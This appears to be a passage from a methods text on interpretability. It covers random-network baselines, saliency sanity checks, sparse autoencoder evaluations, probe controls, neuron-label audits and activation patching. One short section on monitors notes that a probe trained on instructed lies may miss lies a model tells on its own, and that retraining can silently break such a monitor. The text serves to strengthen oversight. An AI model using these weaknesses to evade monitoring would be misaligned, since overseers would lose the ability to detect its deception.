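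To support a claim that a model *learned* to compute something, a result has to beat a baseline without that learning, for example a random network. This test is necessary but weak, since the model may not use what a probe finds, and the researcher may have mislabeled it. Failing the test doesn't rule out that the model uses the information, because a model might rely on something that a random network also carries, such as which word came last.

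### Saliency maps and an objection

Work on saliency maps, which highlight the pixels said to matter most to an image classifier, made random weights a well-known test. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo and colleagues randomised a trained classifier's weights one layer at a time, starting from the output end, and compared the maps before and after. Some methods, such as guided backpropagation, kept producing crisp outlines of the object even though the classifier could no longer recognise it. Those maps resembled the output of an edge detector, which doesn't use the classifier at all. Plain gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to each pixel, passed the test because their maps changed with the weights.

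A map that looks the same for a trained classifier and one with randomised weights can't explain what the trained one learned. Many people also used this randomisation test to rank methods. Binder and colleagues object to the ranking in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks for Evaluations of Deep Neural Network Explanations* (2023). They show that maps containing no information can score very well, because noise before randomisation doesn't resemble noise after it. They also point out that randomising the upper layers leaves the lower ones intact, so a part of the image that causes large activations in the lower layers will probably still have a large effect on the output. A correct map should therefore change only partly, but the test penalises it for the part that stays the same.

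A method whose maps hardly change at all still fails the check, despite this objection. But the objection does mean that more change isn't always better. Researchers need to work out how much a faithful explanation should change under a particular null before they treat similarity as evidence against a method.

### Sparse autoencoders on random transformers

The same check has produced awkward results for sparse autoencoders. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion weights. They compared each trained model with four altered versions:

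- every weight random, with the mean and variance of the trained weights in each matrix
- the same, but with the trained embedding and unembedding matrices kept
- the model as it was before any training
- the trained model with a fresh random vector in place of each token's embedding, so that "Italy" never has the same vector twice

The last version is a control that keeps everything the layers learned but makes the activations unrelated to the text, so labels for its SAE units should be useless.

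Heap and colleagues sampled 100 units from each SAE and had a Llama model label each unit based on the text that activated it. The model then used the label to judge whether the tokens marked in other passages were ones that activate the unit. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

On the largest Pythia model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control stayed near 0.5. The SAEs also reconstructed the random versions' activations about as well as the trained version's. The gap between trained and random scores was wider in small models such as Pythia-70m, and Bricken and colleagues had found in 2023 that similar scores separated trained from random one-layer transformers. So a check on a small model doesn't validate the scores on a large one.

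How can an SAE find units with good labels in a network that has learned nothing? One possibility is that the sparse structure comes from the text. Most words are absent from most sentences, so a vector x that represents a piece of text may be a sum of a few directions out of many. Write this as x = Dz, where the columns of D are the directions and z is a list of mostly zero amounts. Multiplying by any matrix of weights W gives

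Wx = W(Dz) = (WD)z

The directions have changed from D to WD, but the amounts in z are the same and still mostly zero. An SAE can therefore find structure in the output of a random matrix if the input had structure. Transformers aren't purely linear, and Heap and colleagues also found signs that small random networks can make their inputs look sparser. They leave open which effect matters more.

An average over 100 labels hides a difference between the units in the trained and random models, though. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each unit's activation was spread over different tokens. In the trained models the spread grew with depth, as expected if later layers represent more abstract things. In the random models it stayed low, because many units responded to only one token or a few. A unit that fires only on "Tuesday" is very easy to label correctly, so it scores well even though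 it doesn't represent anything the model learned.

Heap and colleagues therefore don't claim that SAEs miss what trained models learn. They also cite work on chess transformers in which SAEs extracted much more structure from trained models than from random ones. They suggest that language may be unusual because its concepts tend to be rare, whereas a useful idea in chess, such as a fork, may come up often.

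### Sparse autoencoders with random parts

We don't know a language model's true features, so we can't count how many of them an SAE has found. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, avoided this problem by making artificial activations from known features. They drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and built each activation vector from about 20 of them. They trained four SAE designs to reconstruct the data, each with 3,200 units and a target of 20 active at a time.

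They measured explained variance, the share of the variation in the vectors that an SAE reproduces, and checked how many of the true features' directions had a close match among its units. In the more realistic version, some features appeared in about 6% of samples and others in about one in 300,000. All four SAE designs explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7 to 9% of the features. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43%.

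The SAEs found almost only the most common features. With the frequencies in this experiment, the most common 8% of features account for more than half of all feature activations, so an SAE can reconstruct most of the data without the rest. Missing a feature that appears once in 300,000 samples may be excusable, but the three designs did even worse when every feature was equally common. They explained about 67% of the variance, and one of them, BatchTopK, recovered 3 of the 3,200 features, while TopK recovered 99.9% of them.

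The artificial features occurred independently of one another, unlike real ones, and TopK's success didn't carry over to a real language model. The experiment still shows that a tool can achieve good reconstruction while finding almost none of the features.

For real activations, Korznikov and colleagues built null versions of the SAE and left the model unchanged. An SAE has an encoder, which computes how active each unit should be, and a decoder, which sets the direction each unit adds to the rebuilt vector. The researchers trained some SAEs with the decoder's directions frozen at random values and others with the encoder's weights frozen. In a "soft-frozen" version, the decoder's directions could change but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting directions. Cosine similarity is 1 for two vectors in the same direction and 0 for vectors at right angles.

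Their summary reports near-ties. Labels for the units scored 0.87, against 0.90 for fully trained SAEs. Predicting a concept from a single unit gave 0.69 against 0.72, and editing facts gave 0.73 against 0.72. For each test, however, the summary uses whichever frozen version did well on it. The full results for BatchTopK, at layer 12 of Google's Gemma-2-2B, are more mixed:

| Test | Fully trained | Soft-frozen decoder | Frozen decoder | Frozen encoder |
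|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.48 |
| Predicting a concept from one unit | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| Editing facts | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.64 |

The 0.69 comes from the frozen decoder and the 0.73 from the soft-frozen one, and neither version matched the trained SAE on every test. Only about 30% of the frozen encoder's units had labels that scored above 0.7. Korznikov and colleagues ran significance tests across two models, three layers and three random seeds, and the fully trained SAEs were significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 comparisons of concept prediction and 20 of 30 comparisons of editing. With only three seeds, the other comparisons may have missed real differences.

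The single-unit result is the most damaging to the usual tests. Guessing scores 0.50, so random directions achieve more than four-fifths of the trained SAE's advantage over guessing. The problem is similar to the salmon's. The test picks whichever of this SAE's 73,728 units best separates, say, positive from negative reviews, and with that many units, some will track almost any common concept by chance.

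The editing result is harder to interpret. Researchers try to change one fact about a subject, such as the country Paris is in, without changing others, such as the language people speak there. The score averages success at changing the target fact with success at preserving the others, so an edit that did nothing would score about 0.5. The frozen decoder's 0.55 is therefore poor. At the other two sites, a later layer of Gemma and a layer of Llama-3-8B, even the fully trained SAEs scored only 0.51 to 0.53, so the near-ties there mostly mean that no method's edits worked.

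That leaves the soft-frozen decoder, which really did match the trained SAE at editing. But "soft-frozen" allows more learning than it sounds. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can be

0.8 × the random starting direction + 0.6 × a learned direction

since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. It can thus have a similarity of about 0.6 to almost any feature, when two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a random start has practically no chance of being within 0.8 of a given feature, which is correct but leaves room for this partial match. They also tried a limit of 0.95, which reduces the learned part to about 0.31, and the editing score fell only to 0.68. So most of the score survives a much tighter limit, though even then the directions aren't purely random.

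Korznikov and colleagues describe their findings as a criticism of how people evaluate SAEs, not of SAEs themselves. They recommend that anyone proposing a new design train the three frozen versions alongside it on the same data and report the gap on each test separately. A large gap would be better evidence of learned features than a high score.

### Different seeds, different features

A tool's results may also depend on chance in its own training. An SAE starts from random weights, which a random seed determines. If an SAE finds the features that a model really has, changing the seed shouldn't change the list of features much.

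Paulo and Belrose (2025) tested this in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*. They trained SAEs on the same model and the same text and changed only the seed. For SAEs with about 131,000 units, trained on a feed-forward block of Llama 3 8B, only about 30% of the features were shared between seeds. TopK SAEs agreed less than an older design did. (Methods for finding circuits can be unstable too, when researchers change minor settings.)

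The other 70% may still be valid. A model could have many more features than an SAE has units, so two SAEs might each find a different selection of real ones. There may also be several equally good ways to divide up the same activations, which is the identifiability problem again. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE's features are a useful way to break up the activations, but not a complete list of what the model uses.

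Two SAEs trained with different seeds on the same random transformer might both find a unit for "Tuesday", since the word is in the text whatever the weights are. Agreement between seeds therefore doesn't prove that the transformer learned the feature. Someone who presents a single SAE unit as a discovery about a model should report how often a similar unit appears with other seeds and whether one appears when the model's weights are random.

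## Test the names given to internal patterns

Even when a result isn't due to chance, researchers may have given it the wrong name. To train a probe, they pick a name first, such as "past tense", and look for activations that predict it. The probe may detect something that only correlates with tense. Researchers who study neurons or SAE units start with a pattern instead and look for words that fit it, but the label they choose may fit only the few examples that suggested it.

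### Training a probe and reading its accuracy

To build a part-of-speech probe, researchers run sentences in which people have tagged every word through the model and store one layer's vector for each word. Without changing the model, they train a classifier to predict the tag from the vector. A linear probe computes a weighted sum of the vector's numbers for each tag and picks the tag with the highest sum. A multilayer probe has neurons between the vector and the tag scores, so it can also find patterns that no weighted sum captures. The researchers then measure accuracy on sentences they held out of training.

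The usual comparison of a probe's accuracy with guessing matters most when one answer is much more common than the others. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) trained linear probes on BERT that were right about 92% of the time on parts of speech and 94% of the time on whether a word belongs to the name of a person, place or other entity. Guessing the most common answer is right 32% of the time on the first task and 86% on the second, since most words aren't part of a name. The part-of-speech probe therefore improved on guessing by about 60 percentage points, compared with about 8 for the entity probe, even though its accuracy was slightly lower.

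Barez and colleagues describe 2016 to 2019 as the period when probing flourished and researchers catalogued a great deal of information in models' activations. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) asked how much of this success was due to the probes themselves. As with the probes on random networks, a probe may only need to recognise the word, since a large probe can memorise that "dog" is a noun.

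Their test gives the probe a meaningless task in the same format. For each distinct word, they picked one of 45 tags at random and used it wherever the word appeared, so "dog" might be tagged as an adverb in every sentence. The probe can get these tags right in new sentences only by recognising the word and recalling its tag.

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

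They probed ELMo, a language model that predates BERT and isn't a transformer.

| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Real tags (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 neurons | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 neurons | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The three probes score almost the same on the real tags. But the large multilayer probe learned the random tags nearly as well, so its 97.3% accuracy on the real tags is poor evidence that ELMo represents parts of speech. Shrinking the hidden layer to 10 neurons lowered accuracy by a tenth of a point and raised selectivity to 16.6. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the probe during training, was the most popular remedy at the time, but it didn't reliably help.

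Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. Linear probes had 97.2% accuracy on ELMo's first layer and 96.6% on its second, but their selectivity was 26.0 on the first and 31.4 on the second. Hewitt and Liang suggest that probes may be slightly more accurate on the first layer because words are easier to identify there.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that control tasks are unlike language, because a word's random tag never changes, whereas "love" is a noun in some sentences and a verb in others. It also objects that the best strategy for a control task is pure memorisation. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a prompt-based probe got 74.5% of the random tags right, only 19.8 points below its score on real ones. By selectivity it was the worst of the probes compared, although an earlier test in the same paper had suggested otherwise. Selectivity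 assumes that success on random tags comes from the probe, but activations that make words easy to identify will help any probe. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes instead to count the bits needed to transmit the labels to someone who already has the activations. Memorising takes extra bits, so this measure penalises it without anyone having to tune the probe's size.

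A control also has to match the shortcut available to the probe, which may have nothing to do with memorising words. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) describes probes on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B that predict whether patching in an activation from the model's written-out reasoning will succeed. Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. The researchers therefore trained control probes on success labels shuffled among activations at the same position. Position helps these control probes as much as it helps the real ones, so any lead over them must come from something else. The probes were scored by AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a random success above a random failure. Guessing gives 0.5. All 50 probes at the layers in the main analysis beat their controls,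 by an average of 0.28 for Llama and 0.26 for Qwen.

### Information the task doesn't need

A probe can pass such checks and still find something the model doesn't need. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) showed this in *Probing the Probing Paradigm* with natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. They trained networks on a version of the task in which every sentence was in the past tense, so tense couldn't help with the answer. Then they probed the networks' sentence vectors for tense, using a mixture of past and present sentences.

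One of these networks averages its vectors over the words of a sentence. A probe on it was 82.8% accurate, compared with 82.9% for the same design trained on an equal number of ordinary examples and 50% for guessing. The probe's test sentences used different verbs from its training sentences, so it couldn't rely on memorising which verbs were past tense.

Most of the information came from the networks' initial word vectors, which had been trained on other text. When the researchers started from random word vectors instead, the two accuracies fell to 63.1% and 63.8%, still above chance and about equal.

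The automatic rule that sorted the experiment's sentences by tense agreed with the benchmark's own labels only 89% of the time, so some present-tense sentences probably got in. A second experiment avoids this problem. Ravichander and colleagues trained a network to detect whether two strings of a's and b's begin with the same letter, and inserted a "c" at a random place in a random half of the strings. The "c" has no bearing on the answer, yet a probe identified which strings contained it with accuracy well above chance. Smaller networks kept less of this irrelevant information. Neither experiment used transformers, but a large transformer has plenty of capacity to keep such information.

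### Removing the property

The obvious next step is to take the property out and see whether the model gets worse at its job. Elazar and colleagues call this amnesic probing. They applied it to BERT's last layer, where the model predicts words:

1. Train a linear probe for the property.
2. Remove from the activations the directions that the probe relies on.
3. Train a new probe on what is left, and repeat until the probe is within one point of always guessing the commonest answer.
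4. Predict words from the altered activations and compare the accuracy with the original.

The procedure can remove hundreds of BERT's 768 directions, which might lower accuracy regardless of what they encode. As a control, Elazar and colleagues removed the same number of random directions. In a second control, they restored the property as an extra input and retrained the output layer. If accuracy recovers, losing that property is enough to explain the drop.

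Before any removal, BERT predicted 94% of words correctly. The table gives all accuracies in percent.

| Property | Commonest answer | Probe | Directions removed | Word prediction without the property | Word prediction without random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (12 classes) | 31.8 | 92.3 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Whether a phrase starts here | 59.3 | 85.1 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
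| Grammatical relation | 11.4 | 76.0 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |

Removing part of speech lowered BERT's score by 32 points, compared with about 4 for removing random directions. Removing phrase starts did no harm, even though they were easy to decode. Across the six properties tested, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with the damage from removal (about 0.09), though six properties are too few to rule out a moderate one. Elazar and colleagues also count grammatical relations as information that BERT uses, but their evidence for that is weak, because the procedure removed 738 of the 768 directions and removing 738 random ones did almost as much damage.

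These figures also come from sentences in which BERT could see the word it was predicting. BERT's training mostly hides the word, and with the word hidden, its accuracy is 57.7% before anything is removed. Removing information about where phrases start lowered accuracy by 0.8 points, compared with about 0.3 for removing random directions. For phrase ends, the drops were 1.5 and 0.4 points. So phrase boundaries may matter a little. BERT could also have used them in earlier layers, as Elazar and colleagues point out.

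*Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) reruns the method with newer ways of removing a property. Mean projection removes the directions that separate the average activations of the classes, and LEACE is designed to erase linear information while changing the activations as little as possible. Both passed the control for lost information in two settings, unlike the original repeated-probe procedure. The 2020 effect sizes are therefore less certain than they appear in the table.

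Small transformers provide a cleaner test because researchers can work out what the task requires. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) examines models trained on nested brackets. The most recent bracket still open determines which closing bracket can come next. After "( [", for example, the next closing bracket must be "]". Probes could decode the most recent open bracket, the depth of nesting, and the distance between brackets in the nested structure. Erasing the directions for depth and distance had almost no effect on performance, while blocking attention to the most recent open bracket made performance collapse. These results aren't directly comparable, because the researchers erased directions in one case and cut a connection in the other, but two of the three decodable variables were dispensable.

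### What a good probe result supports

After all these controls, a probe shows only that a given type of classifier can recover the property from a given layer of a given model, on text like the test set, and can do so better than the known shortcuts allow. For example, *Character Information in Language Models* (2026) studies what models represent about the letters in words, and limits every claim to what a linear probe can decode for words the probe was not trained on.

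If a probe does no better than chance, the model may still be using the information. The information may be at another token position or in a form that a linear probe misses, as *Character Information in Language Models* acknowledges about its own method. Elazar and colleagues' claim that the model cannot be using the information in this case is therefore too strong.

A decodable property may also be a tiny part of what the activations contain. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) predicts the activations from the properties, the reverse of what an ordinary probe does. In the top layers of a model tuned for speech recognition, an ordinary probe could identify the speaker better than its baseline, yet the speaker's identity contributed very little to predicting the activations. This doesn't show whether the model uses the information either, since a small component can have a large effect on the output.

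Decodability is enough for some purposes. A probe that flags requests for help with a cyberattack can be useful even if the model doesn't rely on the information the probe uses, just as an entropy score can be useful for flagging wrong answers. Ravichander and colleagues similarly accept that when people reuse a network's sentence vectors for another task, a probe can show what information the vectors contain, regardless of how it got there.

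This defence works best when the monitor detects something in the input, and is less reliable when it detects the model's own conduct. A probe trained on cases where researchers instructed a model to lie may have learned to detect the instruction, and it would then miss lies the model told without being instructed to. Further training could also remove information that the model doesn't use, and a monitor that relied on that information would fail even if the model's behaviour stayed the same. A monitor therefore needs testing on data similar to what it will process in use, and again after each update to the model.

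### How a language model grades a label

A large model has too many neurons for people to label by hand. In 2023 Bills and colleagues used GPT-4 to label about 300,000 neurons in GPT-2 XL, an older model with 1.5 billion weights. Huang, Geiger and colleagues audited the labels in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023).

GPT-4 wrote a label for each neuron, then used the label to simulate the neuron's activations on a set of text excerpts. The label's score is the correlation between the simulated and real activations, so 1 is perfect. Only about 1,700 labels, or 0.6%, scored 0.8 or more. Heap and colleagues also tested whether labels predict activations, in their case for SAE units, and the scores barely differed between trained and random transformers.

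Each score came from just ten excerpts, five with the neuron's strongest activations and five chosen at random. Huang and colleagues explain what this misses with a neuron that fires only on "2000" but has the label "years 2000 and 2001". The five strongest excerpts all contain "2000", so the label fits them. The mistake can show up only if one of the random excerpts happens to contain "2001". If a fraction n of all excerpts do, the probability is

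1 − (1 − n)⁵ ≈ 5n

If "2001" appears in one excerpt out of 1,000, the chance is about 0.5%. In the other 99.5% of cases, a label that is half wrong can get a perfect score.

### The BERT illusion

The sentences that activate a neuron most strongly can be misleading even when they share a real pattern. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) ran about 625,000 sentences through BERT, took one vector per sentence from the last layer, and looked at the ten sentences that activated a neuron most. For neuron 221, the top sentences from Quora asked about the meaning of songs, those from a set of Wikipedia passages began with a date and described historical events, and those from a collection of novels described characters taking things out of briefcases and pockets.

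To see how common this was, annotators looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences without knowing whether each set held top sentences or randomly drawn sentences. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the sets for neurons, 14% of the randomly drawn sets, and 82% of the sets for random directions, which nobody would expect to represent anything. Neurons averaged 2.5 distinct patterns across the four datasets.

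Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute this partly to geometry. BERT gives similar sentences similar vectors, so the sentences furthest along almost any direction tend to be neighbours with something in common. Each dataset occupies its own region of the space, so the same direction leads to different neighbours in each. The annotators also contributed, as some found patterns much more often than others.

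BERT did have some directions with a stable meaning. The researchers split each dataset's sentences into five groups by how strongly they activated a neuron, then checked whether a given word became steadily more or less common as activation rose. In any single dataset, this held for 23 to 30% of neuron-word pairs. It held in all four datasets for 1.9%, a small share but far more than chance would produce.

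The practical advice is to check a label on several kinds of text. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) argues that the neurons it studies may avoid the illusion because each one promotes a particular next token, and the prompts that activate it most come from at least two parts of a large mixed dataset. Two parts is a weak requirement, and the paper acknowledges that the illusion could still occur.

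### Testing a label in both directions

Huang and colleagues treat a label as a prediction that the neuron fires on everything the label covers and on nothing else. It can be wrong in two ways. In a false positive, the label covers a phrase but the neuron stays silent. In a false negative, the neuron fires on a phrase outside the label. The matching scores are

precision = phrases that fit the label and fire the neuron / all phrases that fit the label

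recall = phrases that fit the label and fire the neuron / all phrases that fire the neuron

A hypothetical neuron responds to dates of every kind but is labeled "months of the year". The test set has 100 sentences with a month, and the neuron fires on 95 of them. It also fires on 380 other phrases in the set, such as "Tuesday", "1987" and "the 4th". As a predictor of when the neuron fires, the label has a precision of 95/100, or 0.95, and a recall of 95/475, or 0.20. If months activate the neuron most strongly, its top examples will all contain a month and the label will look perfect. An engineer who switched the neuron off to disrupt the model's handling of months could also disrupt its handling of other dates.

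Huang and colleagues tested 300 randomly chosen neurons whose labels scored at least 0.8. To catch false positives, they had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases covered by each label and put them into sentences. To catch false negatives, they searched a large body of text for phrases that activated the neuron and had GPT-3.5 judge whether the label covered them. In a manual check, more than 95% of the test sentences were valid.

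Average precision was 0.64, so the neurons did not fire on about a third of what their labels covered. Average recall was 0.50, so half of what made the neurons fire was outside the label. One neuron labeled "days of the week" fired on "Wednesday" in one sentence but not on "Thursday" in another, and also fired in a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence. The labels did contain information, since the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, averaged 0.56, against 0 for labels paired with random neurons. GPT-4's scores did not predict which labels were better (the correlation was −0.1). But all 300 neurons came from the top of GPT-4's scale, and a correlation over such a narrow range is usually weak.

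The test is also stricter than the original claim. Bills and colleagues said that a score above 0.8 meant a label accounted for most of a neuron's strongest activations, whereas Huang and colleagues counted any activation above zero. Someone who only wants to know what activates a neuron most strongly could reasonably object to counting weak activations, but anyone who plans to edit the model needs the stricter test because weak activations also affect the output.

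Huang and colleagues then tested whether neurons chosen by their labels affect the model's answers. They used tasks that depend on a labelled concept, such as converting miles to kilometres or naming a country's capital, and replaced the neurons' values with those from a different input to see if the answer changed to match that input. On most tasks, neurons chosen by their labels had about as much effect as neurons chosen at random. Neurons chosen by labels about numbers had more effect than random ones, but much less than neurons chosen because their activations tracked the concept in the test inputs. No single neuron changed the model's behaviour as expected from its label.

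Some labels are too vague to test as written. More than 30% of those in the 2023 set contain the phrase "related to", as in "mentions of pizza and related food items", which might cover mozzarella, all Italian food, or neither. Another reads "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods", and it is unclear whether a question mark should activate the neuron. Someone has to write down what such a label covers before testing it. The same is true of the descriptions from newer tools, which describe an activation in whole sentences that may each contain several claims.

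### Checking SAE units against human annotations

People can avoid after-the-fact labels by starting from examples they have already annotated. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues did this in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) for SAEs trained on two image models, CLIP and DINOv2. They used bird photographs annotated for 312 attributes, such as breast pattern, and everyday scenes labeled with the objects in them.

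MATCHScore is the F1 score of the unit whose activity best fits the annotations for an attribute. It can also combine up to three units, because an SAE may split "striped belly" into one unit for stripes and another for bellies.

A good match could still come from attributes that occur together. If most birds with spotted breasts also have brown wings, a unit for brown wings will fit "spotted breast" quite well. Klotz and colleagues therefore used an image generator to make pairs of pictures that differ in one attribute, for example a plain breast changed to a spotted one, and discarded failed edits. They count +1 when the matched units switch on, −1 when they switch off and 0 when nothing changes:

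TAPAScore = average change for the added attribute − average change for the removed attribute

Suppose that in 100 such pairs the "spotted" units switch on 50 times and off 10 times, for an average of 0.40. The "plain" units switch off 30 times and never on, for an average of −0.30. The score is the difference between the averages, 0.70.

They compared trained SAEs with an SAE whose weights were random, using their own two metrics and three existing ones on CLIP's activations.

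| Metric | What it scores | Did it separate trained from untrained SAEs? |
|---|---|---|
| MATCHScore | Fit between units and human annotations | Yes, on both datasets |
| TAPAScore | Response of matched units to a single edit | Yes; close to zero when untrained |
| FMS | How well units predict annotated attributes | On everyday scenes, but not on birds |
| MS | How similar the images that activate a unit are | No |
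| CKNNA | Whether neighbouring activations stay neighbours | No; the untrained SAE scored higher |

MS's failure is consistent with the BERT illusion. If similar inputs have similar activations, even a random direction will select inputs that resemble one another, so resemblance is poor evidence that a unit has learned a concept. CKNNA may give the untrained SAE a high score because random projections tend to preserve distances.

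The two metrics that passed on both datasets are the ones Klotz and colleagues invented, so an independent repeat would be useful. They also averaged FMS and MS over all of an SAE's units, though they acknowledge that neither metric was designed to grade a whole SAE. The study tested image models and didn't include language models, although pairs that differ in one respect are easier to make with text, where changing a word is often enough.

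For one SAE design, TopK, the fit with the bird annotations kept improving up to 2,048 units, while the response to edits peaked early and then fell sharply. Anyone who judged those SAEs by their fit to existing photographs would have chosen a size at which many names were wrong, or right only for the usual combinations of attributes. Klotz and colleagues describe the edits as causal validation, but the edits change only the picture, not the model. They can show that spots activate a unit, but not that the unit affects anything the model does next.

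## Change the internal state and see what follows

Klotz and colleagues changed pictures and recorded which SAE units responded. To learn whether a unit affects anything, researchers must change the model's activations during a run. Most do this with activation patching, the method that changed "Italy" to "France" in the "Rome is in" example. A well-chosen patch changes one piece of information and leaves most of the processing the same.

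### Copying one activation across

Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe a procedure with three runs:

1. Run the model on a clean prompt, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in", and store its activations.
2. Run it on a matched corrupted prompt, "The Colosseum is in", and record the output.
3. Run the corrupted prompt again, but replace one activation with the stored one, for example the output of a feed-forward block at the last token of the landmark's name.

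If the third run moves from "Rome" towards "Paris", the copied activation carried something about the landmark that can change the answer. The usual measure is the logit difference, here the logit for "Paris" minus the logit for "Rome":

score = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

Suppose the difference is 3.0 in the clean run, −1.0 in the corrupted run and 2.0 in the patched run. The score is (2.0 + 1.0) / (3.0 + 1.0), or 0.75, so the patch closed three-quarters of the gap between the corrupted and clean runs. A score of 0 means the patch restored none of the clean run's preference for "Paris", and 1 means it restored all of it.

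A high score can be trivial. For example, copying the whole final vector, from which the model computes its logits, gives a score of 1 for any pair of prompts. Researchers therefore repeat the experiment across layers, positions and prompt pairs, as *PatchLens* (2026) notes. They learn most from where the score first rises and how small a part of the model can produce a high score.

The prompt pair also determines what the experiment can find. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) starts with the prompt "The Colosseum is in". Pairing it with an Italian translation traces the language of the prompt, and pairing it with "The Louvre is in" traces the landmark. A pair that differs only in "the city of" and "the country of" traces which fact the prompt asks for. No pair can reveal a component that does the same thing on both prompts. For instance, an experiment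 that pairs a prompt about Angela Merkel with one about Joe Biden will miss any component that represents that the answer should be a country.

### Restoring and damaging

The procedure above inserts a clean activation into a corrupted run to test whether that activation is enough to restore the answer. Researchers can also insert a corrupted activation into a clean run to test whether the clean activation is necessary. In this second test, the damage score is (clean − patched) / (clean − corrupted).

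Heimersheim and Nanda stress that these experiments aren't symmetric. Suppose two heads, A and B, both carry information about the landmark. In one model, either head's clean output is enough to produce the clean answer, while in another, both are required.

| Experiment | Score if either head is enough | Score if the model needs both |
|---|---|---|
| Restore A only | 1 | 0 |
| Restore B only | 1 | 0 |
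| Damage A only | 0 | 1 |
| Damage B only | 0 | 1 |
| Restore both, or damage both | 1 | 1 |

Damaging one head at a time would lead a researcher to conclude wrongly that the first model uses neither head, and restoring one head at a time would lead to the same mistake about the second model. Head A in the second model has half of the information the model needs, even though restoring it alone leaves the output unchanged, so *PatchLens* is wrong to say that an unchanged output means the relevant information was somewhere else. The scores also aren't shares of the work, because the scores for restoring A and restoring B in the first model add up to 2 rather than 1.

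In a longer invented example, Heimersheim and Nanda describe a circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", where a neuron responds to the two words together and raises the logit for "Prize". Damaging one part at a time finds the head, the neuron and the embeddings of both words. Restoring one part at a time finds only the neuron, because its clean value already reflects every earlier step.

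Neither experiment shows how the parts connect. An early head might affect the answer only through a later neuron, or it might add to the answer directly while the neuron adjusts how strong that effect is. Path patching separates these cases by letting a changed activation reach only one chosen later component.

### Choices that change the finding

In 2022, Kevin Meng and colleagues introduced causal tracing, a version of patching that corrupts a prompt by adding random noise to the embeddings of its subject, such as "The Eiffel Tower". It therefore needs no matching prompt about the Colosseum. They found that the processing of facts was concentrated in the feed-forward blocks of early-middle layers.

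Zhang and Nanda repeated the experiment on GPT-2 XL with 145 pairs of factual prompts, restoring several neighbouring feed-forward blocks at a time. With noise, the scores peaked clearly around layer 16. This peak was two to five times as high as when they swapped one subject for another, depending on how many blocks they restored together. They don't conclude that the result with noise is false, and in some arithmetic tasks the swap gave the sharper peak. But someone who had used only one method would have misjudged how strongly the evidence pointed to the layers around 16.

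They looked for an explanation in a different task. GPT-2 small, a 12-layer model, can finish a sentence such as "Mary and John went shopping, and John gave some milk to" with "Mary". Kevin Wang and colleagues had already identified the attention heads involved. Some, called name movers, copy a name to the end of the sentence, and others steer the name movers away from the repeated name.

On clean prompts, the name movers gave the correct name an average attention weight of 0.58. Swapping the repeated name for the other one kept this pattern but exchanged the two names' roles. With noise, the two names got weights of 0.26 and 0.21, so the heads no longer clearly selected either. Restoring the heads that steer the name movers brought back the full preference for "Mary" after a swap (a score of 1.04), but only about half after noise (0.49). The noise apparently disrupted the mechanism as well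 as removing the information.

The choice of words to corrupt mattered even more. When Zhang and Nanda corrupted the second "John", their methods missed most of the three name movers, but almost every method found all three when they corrupted "Mary" and the first "John" instead.

The choice of metric can hide components too. GPT-2 small has two heads that lower the score of the correct name. In one experiment, the correct name had a probability of only 0.03 in the corrupted run, so no patch could lower it by more than 0.03. Patching one of the two heads lowered it by 0.022, which was too little to stand out from the other heads. Logits have no lower limit, and both heads stood out when the effect was measured by logit difference.

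Probability also makes equal contributions look unequal. Adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore prefer the logit difference, though it can give a positive score to a patch that only scrambles the model. In the worked example, a patch that removed the model's preference between "Paris" and "Rome" would raise the difference from −1 to 0 and score 0.25. Checking the two logits separately can expose this. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend computing several metrics, which takes little time compared with running the model.

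The score from patching several layers together measures the effect of the whole group, so it would be wrong to credit the layer in the middle. When Zhang and Nanda repeated Meng and colleagues' original set-up, restoring three, five or ten adjacent blocks together gave peaks 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times as high as the sum of the effects of restoring each block separately.

### What to put in an activation's place

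Ablation often needs no second prompt, but something has to replace the value that a researcher removes.

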